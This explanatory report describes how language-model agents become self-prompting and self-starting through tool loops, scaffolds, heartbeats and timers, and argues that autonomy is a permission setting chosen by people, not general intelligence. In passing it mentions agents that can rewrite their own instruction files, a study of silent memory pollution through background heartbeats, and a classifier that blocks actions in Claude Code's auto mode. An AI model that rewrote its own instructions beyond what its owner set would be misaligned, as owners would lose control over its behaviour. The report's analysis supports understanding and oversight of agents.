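# Self-directing AI and responding AI, and why autonomy is not general intelligence

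## Models, prompts, agents and the two questions

Most AI products in use in 2026 run on large language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply. People use these models in two different ways. In the first, someone types a question into a chat window, the model answers, and nothing more happens until the person types again. In the second, someone gives the system a job, such as repairing a faulty code base, leaves it to work overnight, and looks at the result in the morning. Writers call systems of the second sort autonomous, agentic or self-directing, and some see their autonomy as a step towards a higher form of intelligence.

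AI agents can already work overnight. Cognition, a software company, sells an AI software engineer called Devin, which takes on jobs such as moving a company's old code to a new system. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's head of research, Silas Alberti, had tried nearly every version of Anthropic's model Claude inside Devin and named Claude Fable 5 as the first he would trust to run overnight. Anthropic sells Claude and published this customer story on its own website, so the claim deserves some skepticism. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent an empty project folder and asked it to build a design tool from scratch. It ran for about 25 hours without interruption and produced about 30,000 lines of code.

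One of these models can answer a question about the capital of Peru in seconds, and the same model can work on a repair overnight. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which fix how the model turns input into output. The weights do not change between these tasks, so the difference in behaviour has to come from what goes into the model and what other software does with its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a *model*, such as GPT-5, from a *system*, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

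### One model call

A model call is one use of a trained model. The model receives text, returns text, and keeps nothing afterwards. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who connect their own software to Claude, gives a minimal example. The program sends "Hello, Claude" and receives "Hello!", along with a marker that the reply is complete and a count of the tokens used, 12 in and 6 out. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which these models process text.

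Suppose the person then asks for a description of language models. The program has to send the first greeting, the first reply and then the new question, because the interface is "stateless", meaning that by default nothing carries over from one call to the next. The conversation seems continuous because the chat software keeps a transcript and sends all of it again each time.

The model's only record of a conversation is the transcript, and the earlier replies in it don't need to be genuine. Anthropic describes how a programmer can invent a reply, put it in Claude's place and send it, and the model continues from there. A programmer can even supply the first words of the answer. In one example, the question offers three Latin names for the ant, the programmer writes "The answer is (" on the model's behalf, and the model adds the single letter C. Anthropic is also testing an arrangement in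 which its own servers hold the transcript for a short while, so that the customer's program sends only what is new. This changes where the transcript is stored but doesn't change the model's weights.

Between calls, the model is not running on that conversation. Unlike a person waiting by a telephone, it does not think about the last question or get bored. The next message could arrive after a second or a month, and the model could not tell which unless the new text contained a date.

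Many current models generate a long "chain of thought", or intermediate working, before the final answer. This working is part of a single call, which ends in the same way as the one that returned "Hello!", although on a hard problem the working can take long enough to look like independent activity.

The prompt is everything that goes into a call. It includes the person's question, the transcript so far, any attached documents, and usually some standing instructions from the company that built the product, which the person never sees. The context window limits how long the prompt can be. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines it as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, and compares it to a working memory, as distinct from the text used in training. On Anthropic's newer models, it holds up to a million tokens, enough for several long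 novels.

A night's work can still fill the context window. When that happens in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the software replaces the conversation so far with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early on may get lost. A rule the user gave at nine in the evening may therefore no longer be in the prompt at three in the morning. Anthropic recommends writing lasting rules in a separate file, which the software loads at the start of every session.

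### What a scaffold and a tool add

A model call produces only text, so it cannot repair anything. A tool connects that text to the world. It is ordinary software, such as a web search or a command that edits a file, which the model can request by producing text in an agreed format. Another program detects the request, runs the tool and puts the result into the next prompt.

That other program is the scaffold. It builds the prompts, runs the tools, stores notes and decides when to call the model again. For example, a user might type "fix the failing tests", where the tests are small programs that check whether the main one works. The first prompt contains those four words and a list of available tools, and the model responds with a request to run the tests. The scaffold runs them and passes the error messages to the model. In later calls, the model requests a search for the relevant files,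 then their contents, then an edit, then another test run. The user writes only the original instruction, and the loop between model and scaffold produces every later prompt.

The scaffold also provides a form of memory between sessions. A new Claude Code session starts with an empty transcript, but the agent saves notes as it works, such as the user's preferences, and the software loads up to the first 200 lines of the notes file into each new session. An agent that seems to have learned something since yesterday may only have notes from an earlier session in its prompt.

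Engineers also use the word "harness", but they disagree about how it differs from "scaffold". In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) reserve "harness" for the software that keeps the cycle of calls and actions going, and use "scaffold" for extras such as memory and special tools. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, defines a harness as the software scaffold around an agent, which makes the two words nearly synonyms. This report uses "scaffold" for everything around the model, because one word is enough to distinguish it from the model itself.

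An agent is a model together with a scaffold that lets it take actions and see their results over several steps. A run is one stretch of this work, from the event that starts it to the point where it stops. This is a working definition of an agent, as there is no standard one, according to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), which compares OpenAI's definition with Anthropic's. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires that the model "dynamically direct" its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's own *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a looser definition to count agents, which includes any AI system with tools that let it take actions.

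*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent in its glossary as a system that makes plans and carries out multi-step tasks "with little to no human oversight". Under this definition, a coding agent stops being an agent if it has to ask permission before every edit, even though its model, tools and skill haven't changed. The definition also makes agents autonomous by definition instead of leaving their autonomy to be checked. Reid and colleagues avoid these problems. They call a system an agent if it plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats, and they treat the amount of human approval along the way as a separate matter.

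### Agency, autonomy and intelligence

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) note in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that writers often use "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably, and then distinguish the two. Agency is the capacity to act towards goals and to adjust those actions according to their effects. Operational autonomy, the usual engineering sense of "autonomy", is how far a system is allowed to run without a person's involvement.

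Their example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. Its agency is low because it can do very little, but its autonomy is high if it runs in the background all day, working through sums that nobody checks. A second agent that has many tools but regularly stops to ask its user for guidance has more agency and less autonomy. With coding agents, people also often confuse autonomy with agentic skill, which is the ability to do long tasks with many actions. An agent can have a lot of this skill even if its owner insists on approving each step.

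Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, divide the field differently. They treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, including representing the environment, having goals, planning and learning from surprises. The seventh is autonomy, the capacity to exercise the other six more or less without outside control. On this account, a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when the floor gets dusty is a modest sort of agent, and so is a sponge larva, which swims towards light and looks for a place to settle. Lassiter and Bent likewise count autonomy as one of five dimensions of agency. This scheme suits comparisons of animals and machines, but it is less useful for software whose owner can change how much it does unsupervised by changing only one setting. For such software, it helps to keep autonomy separate from agency, as Feng and colleagues do.

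Words like "plan" and "choose" also need care. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent plans, they mean that it produces outputs that would count as planning if a person had produced them. They make no claim about understanding or intent. The words are convenient and mostly harmless when read this way.

General intelligence is competence across a wide range of cognitive tasks, whoever sets them. A student can show intelligence in an examination without having written the questions. Researchers have proposed much more exact definitions, some of which include a measure of independence, but the plain sense is enough for now. It is close to what Bengio and colleagues mean by "general-purpose" AI, which performs a wide variety of tasks, whereas a specialised system performs one. General intelligence comes in degrees, and competence can be uneven across fields. Reid and colleagues describe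 current agents as "jagged", strong in software, where a program can check the result at once, and weaker in law, where a qualified person has to check it.

### Three meanings of "directs itself"

The phrase "directs itself" runs together three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

A system is self-prompting when its own output becomes part of its next input with no person in between. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* gives the example of a web designer who asks a coding agent for a "like" button. The agent gets the existing code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns something that appears to work. This takes several model calls, and the designer wrote the prompt for only the first. The agent then stops until the designer types again.

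A system is self-starting when its own earlier output helps decide when it next runs. An agent that summarises a team's messages every morning does not qualify, even though nobody is there to start it, because a person set the timer and it would run regardless of what the agent wrote the day before. Anthropic's *Scheduled tasks* describes a feature that does qualify. When a programmer asks Claude to monitor a proposed code change without giving an interval, the model's output after each check sets the delay before the next one, from one minute to one hour. The delay is short while colleagues are still commenting and longer once activity slows.

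A system is self-directing when it chooses its goals, not only how to pursue the goals it was given. A driverless taxi picks its lane, speed and route, but the passenger chooses the destination. The taxi would be self-directing if it decided for itself where to go. Chai and Railton use the same example to describe the current state of AI, in which people still specify most of the goals and the system has freedom in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans.

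Products are moving into a grey area between these two. Anthropic sorts its loops by what the user hands over: first the checking, then the decision when to stop, then the trigger, and finally the prompt itself. One loop of the last kind checks for new bug reports every hour, has agents work on a fix for each, and continues until it has dealt with them all. Nobody writes a prompt for any particular bug, but somebody wrote the standing instruction to deal with bugs, so on a strict reading the agent is still working out how to do a task it was given. Definitions of autonomy can hide the difference between choosing a task and working out how to do it. Anthropic's researchers informally describe an agent with high autonomy as one that decides "what to do and how to do it", which covers both the taxi's destination and its route.

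### The two questions

Azim Shaik, who designs software systems for a bank, says these properties make a difference in kind. His 2025 blog post for Communications of the ACM, *AI's Next Leap*, is typical of much popular writing on the subject. Shaik contrasts "reactive" models, which wait for a query, with agentic systems, which plan and act towards a broad objective, and calls the move from one to the other a fundamental shift. A sceptic can reply that the underlying model is the same, that a kettle doesn't become a new kind of thing when it is plugged into a time switch, and that timers and loops are among the oldest devices in computing.

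Is having these properties the same as being more intelligent? Shaik treats agentic AI as a crucial step toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like competence across a wide range of tasks. Chai and Railton argue more carefully that agency is central to how AI systems can become more intelligent, because acting is also a way of learning. Feng and colleagues hold that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Chai and Railton are explaining how a system becomes intelligent over time by trying things and seeing what happens, while Feng and colleagues start from an agent whose abilities are already fixed and ask how much of the work its user should leave to it.

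## How a model comes to prompt itself

An agent that works overnight on one instruction may need hundreds of prompts, and its user writes only the first. The others come from feedback, in which text that the system produced earlier goes back to the model as input. This happens in loops at four scales, from a fraction of a word to days or weeks. The smallest loop runs inside every chatbot reply, and each larger loop contains the smaller ones.

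### One token at a time

A language model generates text one token at a time. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model picks one token, usually at random but weighted towards the likely ones, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This continues until the software picks a token that marks the end of the reply or the reply reaches a length limit.

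In symbols, if the prompt is x and the reply consists of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the whole reply is

P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

where the bar means "given". The first token depends only on the prompt. Every later token also depends on the model's own earlier ones.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent works and shows a sample of the data that arrives while the model is replying. The answer comes in pieces, first "forty-" and then "two!". If the software had happened to pick "fifty-" instead, the model would have had to continue from there. It cannot take a token back, but it can correct the mistake in later ones.

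The term "self-prompting" is more useful if it is reserved for feedback from one model call to the next. Its literal definition also covers generating a single reply, since output becomes input hundreds of times with no person in between, and would therefore make every chatbot self-prompting.

### Reasoning before an answer

Reasoning uses the same token loop. Suppose someone asks for 17 times 24. A model that answers at once has to produce 408 in very few tokens. If it first writes that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, both numbers are in its input when it reaches the answer, so it only has to add them.

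The weakness of scratch paper is that nobody checks it. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, with and without written reasoning. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, the model got 28.7% right when it answered directly and 29.4% when it reasoned first. On Fever, where the task is to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, reasoning lowered accuracy from 57.1% to 56.3%. *ReAct* also examined 50 of the wrong HotpotQA answers that came with reasoning, and in 56% of them the model had made up a fact or a step. Once an invented fact is in the text, the model builds on it as it would on a true one.

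Developers now train models to reason at length, and current models gain far more from it than PaLM did. Still, reasoning alone adds no information from outside the call.

### The tool loop

Tools do bring in outside information, and they are what turns a model into an agent. Here is the whole algorithm, slightly simplified:

```
transcript = standing instructions + list of tools + user's request
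steps = 0

repeat:
    prompt = build_prompt(transcript)
    output = call_model(prompt)
    add output to transcript
    action = parse(output)

    if there is no action:
        show output to the user
        stop

    result = execute(action)
    add result to transcript
    steps = steps + 1

    if steps = limit:
        stop
```

Only the `call_model` line uses the model. The rest is ordinary software, and a competent programmer could write a crude version in an afternoon. The model prompts itself because two of the lines add text to the transcript, and the next prompt includes that text.

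The loop usually ends when the model produces an output with no tool request. Bolin describes the same rule in Codex, where such a message returns control to the user. The message may report that the work is done or ask the user a question. In either case, the model's output ends the run, and no other part of the system has to confirm that the task is complete. Many scaffolds also limit the number of steps as a safeguard.

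Bolin's example is a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The table shows the five model calls in such a run. The first tool request and the closing message follow Bolin's example, and the steps in between are illustrative.

| Call | What enters the prompt | What the model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions, list of tools, permissions, name of the current folder, the user's request | Some reasoning, and a request to print the README |
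| 2 | That reasoning, that request, and the text of the README | A request to list the project's files |
| 3 | That request and the list of files | A request to insert a diagram of the client and the server |
| 4 | That request and a confirmation that the file has changed | A request to print the new README |
| 5 | That request and the new text | A message that the diagram is in place, with no tool request |

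Each prompt also contains everything from the rows above it. By the fifth call, the user's single sentence is near the top of a long document, and everything below it is either the model's output or the result of a tool call the model made.

Because every call resends all this, a run in which each step adds 1,000 tokens sends 100,000 on the hundredth call and about five million in total. Bolin acknowledges that the amount of data sent grows with the square of the number of steps. The computation doesn't have to grow that fast, because each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so OpenAI's servers can reuse the work they did on it. Codex's engineers take care to preserve this reuse. An early bug prevented it by listing the tools in a different order from one call to the next.

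The model's reasoning from the first call also becomes part of the input to the next call. Codex sends it back in encrypted form with the next request, and OpenAI's servers decrypt it for the model.

Every item that Codex's software puts into the first prompt has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. The note about the current folder has the role "user", although no user typed it. If the folder changes during the run, the software adds another "user" message naming the new folder. To the model, "user" is a label on text, which either a program or a person can apply.

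### ReAct and AutoGPT

The tool loop in roughly this form goes back to ReAct, the 2022 paper by Yao and colleagues, who worked at Princeton and Google. They describe an agent that receives an observation o and takes an action a at each step. Its context at step t is everything that has happened so far:

c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

The new idea in the ReAct paper was to count a piece of free text, called a thought, as another kind of action. A search returns a result, but a thought returns nothing and doesn't affect the outside world. Its only effect is to add text to the model's context. For example, the agent might note that it has found the salt and still needs the pepper, and this note is then in the context when the model produces its next move.

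For the Wikipedia questions, the model had three actions: search for a page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. Thoughts with actions scored higher than actions alone on both tests, 27.4% to 25.7% on HotpotQA and 60.9% to 58.9% on Fever, but on HotpotQA, reasoning with no actions did better than either. In the 50 wrong HotpotQA answers that the researchers read, invented facts no longer caused any of the failures, while reasoning errors rose from 16% to 47%. In one common reasoning error, the model kept repeating the same thought and action.

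ReAct did much better on tasks that need many actions. It beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and by 10 points in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Nobody had trained PaLM for either task. Its weights were frozen, and its prompt included just one or two worked examples.

The reason for this success is in dispute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments in which performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the test problem. The gains did not come from mixing thoughts with actions or from the content of the thoughts, and trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, could hurt performance. If this is right, ReAct is poor evidence that writing down thoughts makes a model better at planning. It is still good evidence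 for the narrower claim that matters for self-prompting, that a model could carry on a chain of actions from its own earlier output without retraining.

AutoGPT brought the idea to the general public. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small video game company, released it on 30 March 2023, a few weeks after GPT-4 came out. The user gave the agent a name, a role, an objective and up to five sub-goals. AutoGPT then had GPT-4 break the objective into smaller tasks and work through them, using the web and files on the user's computer. People tried it on market research and recipes. One user set up a copy called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted rude tweets about human beings.

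AutoGPT didn't work very well. It often repeated subtasks it had already done, and because it relied on its own feedback, one mistake led to others. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it went "off the rails" because of its limited context window. It was also expensive, and much of the money could go on repeated work. At GPT-4's lowest price of three cents per thousand input tokens, a prompt of 8,000 tokens cost 24 cents, so a hundred such steps cost $24, not counting output.

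### What newer agents add

The loop has hardly changed since. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, writes that most agents are built around it, from coding agents such as Claude Code to personal assistants such as OpenClaw. The models are much better, and developers now train them to request tools instead of relying on a few worked examples in the prompt. The other improvements have been to the scaffold.

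Codex now deals with Karpathy's complaint by shortening long conversations automatically, as Claude Code does. In an early release, the user had to type a command to do this, so somebody had to notice during a long run that room was running out.

Another addition deals with agents that stop too early. Claude Code lets the user set a condition for finishing, such as a homepage scoring 90 on Lighthouse, a tool that grades web pages. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), a second model checks the condition each time Claude is about to stop and sends Claude back to work if it hasn't been met, up to a number of tries the user chooses. The second model thus supplies the prompt that a person would otherwise have to give by reading the result and typing "keep going".

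Engineers have also made long runs harder to break. A 2026 conference talk summarised by AI Engineer describes an older design in which one crashed process could destroy hours of work. The newer design splits the agent into a program that coordinates the work but stores nothing itself, a permanent log of everything that happens, and separate containers that run the tools. If the coordinating program crashes, a new copy can read the log and continue, because everything the next model call needs is text or data in storage.

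Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) observes that scaffolds contain assumptions about what Claude can't do on its own, and that these become outdated as the models improve. A scaffold from a year ago may contain workarounds for problems that no longer exist.

### What happens between runs

Prakash describes an agent that keeps a factory supplied with parts. When a part runs low, the agent gets quotes from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for delivery. The agent works only briefly between these waits. Keeping the tool loop running for three weeks would make no sense, so the run ends, and something else has to start the next one.

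An early example is *MemGPT* (2023), a design that treats a language model a little like a computer's processor. An event triggers each use of the model. The event can be a message from the user, a warning that the context is nearly full, a notice that someone has logged in, or a timer. The scaffold turns every event into plain text and adds it to the prompt. *MemGPT* says that timers let the system run "unprompted", but the model still gets a prompt, which the software sends when the timer goes off.

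In MemGPT, a flag also determines whether the model runs again straight away. The model can attach this flag when it requests a tool. If it does, the scaffold adds the tool's result to the context and calls the model again, which continues the tool loop. Otherwise, the system returns to the slower event loop and waits for the next event.

Products of this kind became common in 2026 under the name "always-on agents". The name is misleading, as Anthropic's guide for companies, *Building always-on agents* (2026), says at the start, because an always-on agent "spends most of its time asleep". When an event arrives, the agent wakes, works through its task, saves some information about what happened and goes back to sleep. No model runs while the agent is asleep, so it uses no tokens. Each run uses the same tool loop as other agents.

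Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide for programmers who use its servers, describes such agents as "durable identities, not always-on processes". When an agent sleeps, it keeps its stored data and schedules but loses anything held only in the running program's memory. An agent described as working for a month may have existed for most of that time as a few database entries.

Anthropic lists five parts that turn an ordinary agent into an always-on one: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

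In Anthropic's design, every source of events, such as an email account or a calendar, writes its events to a permanent list called the event inbox. A separate program reads the list and starts the agent. If the sources called the agent directly, two events arriving together might start two competing runs, and a crash could lose an event for good. The list also records which events the agent has handled and can discard duplicates, so that an email that arrives twice doesn't get two replies.

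Timers put events into the inbox even when nothing has happened in the outside world. Permissions determine what the agent may do without asking. The outbox carries results to the user, who isn't at a chat window when the run ends and may not know that the run took place.

Memory connects one run with the next, usually through files like the notes that Claude Code keeps. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories that a developer can export, edit and trace to the session that produced them. Several agents can share a set of files, and some may have read-only access.

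OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent on one's own computer, works in a similar way. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides OpenClaw's memory into two layers. Short-term memory is the current session's transcript, which lasts until a reset. Long-term memory consists of files, mainly one for lasting knowledge and a series of daily notes. Before OpenClaw shortens a long transcript, it can have a model choose which parts to save to the files.

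The agent can also edit the files that hold its personality and operating instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent can change its own later behaviour this way. This feedback acts over a much longer period than the tool loop allows. A sentence that the model adds to its instructions on Monday is part of its prompt on Friday, possibly with the same standing as something its owner wrote. The weights stay the same, and the owner can undo the change by deleting the sentence.

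### The heartbeat

OpenClaw shows that an agent needs little machinery to start working without a new request. *Your AI agent will run your errands*, by MK, reports that Peter Steinberger created the program and then joined OpenAI in February 2026, while OpenClaw moved to a foundation. Users connect it to their email, calendar and messaging apps. Every so often, a timer starts a run that nobody asked for at that moment, which the project calls a heartbeat.

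According to OpenClaw's documentation, the software sends the model a short standard message every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some ways of logging in to Anthropic's models. The message tells the model to read a file called HEARTBEAT.md if there is one, to follow it strictly and not to revive tasks from earlier chats. It ends with "If nothing needs attention, reply HEARTBEAT_OK."

The file is a checklist, and the documentation gives an example with three items: look for anything urgent in the inboxes, check in with the user during the day if nothing else is pending, and write down what is missing if a task is stuck. If the model replies HEARTBEAT_OK, the software discards the reply. Any other reply counts as an alert. The user chooses where alerts go, and by default they don't leave the program.

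The software skips many heartbeats without calling the model. It does so outside the hours the user has set, when other work is under way, or when the checklist file is empty. But if the file is missing, the heartbeat goes ahead and the model has to work out what to do from the rest of its context.

Skipping heartbeats saves a significant amount of money. A heartbeat normally runs in the agent's main session and sends the full conversation, which OpenClaw puts at around 100,000 tokens. Running one every half hour uses nearly five million tokens a day, mostly on checks that find nothing has happened. A setting that starts each heartbeat in a fresh session cuts the total to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens per heartbeat.

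The model receives the standard text verbatim, as a user message. To the model, Zhang and colleagues write, a heartbeat is "another ordinary user message". Hermes Agent, a rival open-source program, does the same. *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, from its maker Nous Research, explains that the program inserts the heartbeat as a normal user turn, and only when the session is idle. So when an agent appears to wake up and look around, the model is answering a message as it always does, but the message came from a timer and the software labeled it as the user's.

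By the autumn of 2026, several companies were selling assistants with this kind of behaviour to a much wider public. *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026), a column by an investor who has tested some of them, lists Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots, GrokBot, Copilot, Anthropic's Duet and Instinct, from a startup of the same name. These assistants monitor a user's inbox, calendar and to-do list and send reminders or suggest actions before the user asks. Siegler thinks this is why they may succeed where Siri and Alexa disappointed.

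### Who sets the timer

An agent that sends an unrequested warning about a missed deadline usually didn't start itself, though it looks as if it did. With OpenClaw's default settings, a heartbeat starts the agent every 30 minutes because a developer chose that interval and the user didn't change it. Such an agent prompts itself within each run, but it isn't self-starting, and neither is one that summarises a team's messages every morning.

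Claude Code offers both kinds of timer in a single command, and only the one whose delays the model picks is self-starting. The model uses an ordinary tool to request a wake-up after a certain delay, just as it would request a search or an edit, and the scaffold sets the clock. The software shows the user the delay and the model's stated reason for it. The model can end the loop by calling the same tool with an instruction to stop. If it neither requests a wake-up nor stops the loop, Anthropic's software schedules one fallback wake-up about 20 minutes later, and if that run doesn't set another, the loop ends.

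People still set the bounds. The software limits each delay, the user can cancel the loop, and it expires after seven days so that a forgotten loop doesn't run forever. The loop does differ from a fixed alarm, but technically only in that the model chooses the delay.

OpenClaw's heartbeat can let an agent set its own schedule without any new software. The heartbeat checklist can give each task its own interval, such as every 30 minutes for the inbox and every two hours for the calendar. When no task is due, the software skips the heartbeat. The agent can edit the checklist if the user asks it to, and the user can add a standing instruction to keep it up to date. If the agent changes the calendar interval from two hours to six, it changes when it will next run. If it empties the file, the heartbeat stops running the agent until someone, or another run, fills the file again.

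A model that has these tools may rarely use them. Shapira and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to a chat server, and had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks in early 2026. Four agents used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Any of them could have worked towards a goal by itself, by writing next steps into its checklist or scheduling a job for later, but they did this very rarely. Mostly they asked their owners for detailed instructions, and one agent, Ash, did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously.

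Faulty software may explain some of this. Heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed to fire, and a person had to notice and restart them. But after an update fixed part of the problem, Shapira and colleagues still saw no agent organise its own work in this way without explicit instructions. They found that making an agent act autonomously was more like traditional programming than one might expect, except that the program was in English. Models have improved since February, and Anthropic's guide says that better judgement is one reason always-on agents have returned. Even so, the study is a good reason not to assume that an agent does everything its list of features suggests.

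A delayed action doesn't always need a timer. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to share some slides once they have been approved. A later discussion about revisions is relevant, but the agent shouldn't send the slides yet. When the approval arrives, it should send them without being asked again, and only once.

The system stores each intention as a record with a goal, an optional condition, a note of whether it applies once or repeatedly, and pointers to the messages that support it. When something new happens, the model compares it with the stored intentions and decides whether to act, look for a missing fact or wait. The software removes a one-off intention after the action is sent.

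Bei and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of delayed tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. The hit rate rose from 43% with no memory system to 70%, while the false-alarm rate fell from 22.5% to 10%. The best competing memory system had a hit rate of 64%, with slightly fewer false alarms. Outside events still determine when the model runs, and the agent's earlier output affects whether it acts once it is running. This is a weaker property than self-starting, although a user waiting for the slides would hardly notice the difference.

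The improvement came without any change to the model's parameters, as it did in ReAct four years earlier. Developers train models for long tasks, so a model from 2026 handles these loops better than one from 2022, but that training ends before the agent starts work. A person could do the scaffold's job by hand, copying each prompt of an overnight run into a separate model call, running the tools, and pasting in the heartbeat text every half hour. Given the same prompts and settings, the model would compute the same probabilities for its next token. Whether or not the feedback amounts to a difference in kind, the model stays the same from one loop to the next, and the only changes are in who or what supplies the next input and when.

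## Autonomy as a setting chosen by people

Someone using Claude Code can change how independently it works by pressing Shift+Tab, which switches the session to the next permission mode. In the strictest mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that could do damage, and in the loosest it works through the job with hardly any checks. The model, tools and task are the same in both.

By autonomy, engineers usually mean something like a setting that people choose. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat how far an agent runs without its user as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They give the example of a calculator agent, which has very little agency but a lot of autonomy.

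### The controls

Claude Code's modes illustrate the choices involved. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In a looser mode, it can edit files in the project folder without asking but still asks about most other commands. In plan mode, it can read and explore, but normally needs the user's approval for a written plan before it edits anything. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that go beyond the request. The loosest mode, bypassPermissions, skips nearly all of these checks.

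Users can also write rules for specific commands. An allow rule lets the agent run a command without asking for permission, so it can, for example, run the tests as often as it needs to. A deny rule blocks a command in every mode, including the most permissive.

Once the agent is running, the user can interrupt it, or the agent can stop and ask a question. Whether it asks depends on both the model's own judgement and the scaffold. Auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without asking for clarification, so the same model may ask less often because the user has switched modes.

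The company that makes an agent sets its default level of autonomy. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its individual and team plans would begin in auto mode instead of Manual mode from 14 August 2026, unless the user had already chosen otherwise. People who had never opened the settings got a more autonomous agent without needing a new model.

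### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels of autonomy by the user's role. To show that the level can change while everything else stays fixed, they use one agent and one request as an example. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents on the user's computer. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

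At level 1, the user is an operator. The user decides to start with a web search, and the agent suggests search terms. The user reads the reports and asks for a summary of one. Later the user downloads some data and opens a code editor, where the agent offers to complete lines of code. The agent may well be able to plan the whole project, but it leaves the planning to the user.

At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The agent reads and summarises reports while the user handles the hypotheses and the data analysis. When the agent reaches a paywall, it tells the user, who lets it skip the article. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over its part.

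The user becomes a consultant at level 3. The agent now does the planning and most of the work, and asks the user for advice on which parts of the literature to explore. The user can't edit its output directly but can comment on it. If the user says it is too early to plan data analysis, the agent removes that step.

At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan but doesn't wait for comments. It chooses the datasets itself and contacts the user only when it needs a password, a key for an analysis tool or a sign-off on the format of the report. If the user has no key, the agent changes the analysis so that it doesn't need one.

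At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent turns the original request into a finished report with code and figures, while the user can only read the activity log and press an emergency stop. Feng and colleagues have reservations about this level because small errors can build up when nobody corrects them. They see a case for it inside a closed simulation, or where the material is so complex that a person's help would make the result worse.

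The example shows that people can limit a strong agent's autonomy as much as they like. Because that agent is capable enough for level 5 from the start, the example doesn't show that people can also raise a weak agent's autonomy.

### Scales that mix ability with permission

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts its scale from the one the car industry uses for self-driving. Level 0 of the paper's scale is for systems that act only as their principal (the person or people in charge) dictates. The table lines up the two scales by level number, although the levels don't match exactly.

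| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: what the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | One automated task, with direct oversight of everything else |
| 2 | Collaborator | A range of tasks, while a person stays ready to take control |
| 3 | Consultant | Most tasks, with a person's input on critical decisions |
| 4 | Approver | All tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them |
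| 5 | Observer | All tasks without oversight or control |

The right-hand column is mostly about ability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity to act without external direction, and they put Waymo's driverless taxi at level 4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at level 3 and ChatGPT-3.5 at level 2. Suppose Waymo put an employee in every car to confirm each turn. The car would be just as able to drive itself, so its level shouldn't change under this definition, but it would fall a long way under Feng and colleagues' definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognise that a change in deployment can change an agent's profile. But using a single number for both ability and deployment makes it hard to ask whether one can change without the other, and Feng and colleagues' narrower definition works better for that question.

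Companies need the distinction too. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong et al., 2026) describes how ExxonMobil grades its agents on two five-point scales, one for what an agent is technically capable of and one for what the company allows. Both of the paper's example agents run one level below their capability. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could work unsupervised towards a general goal, but a person monitors it and approves consequential steps because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data later in the process. The second helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company limits it to advice because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed in a well.

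### What users choose in practice

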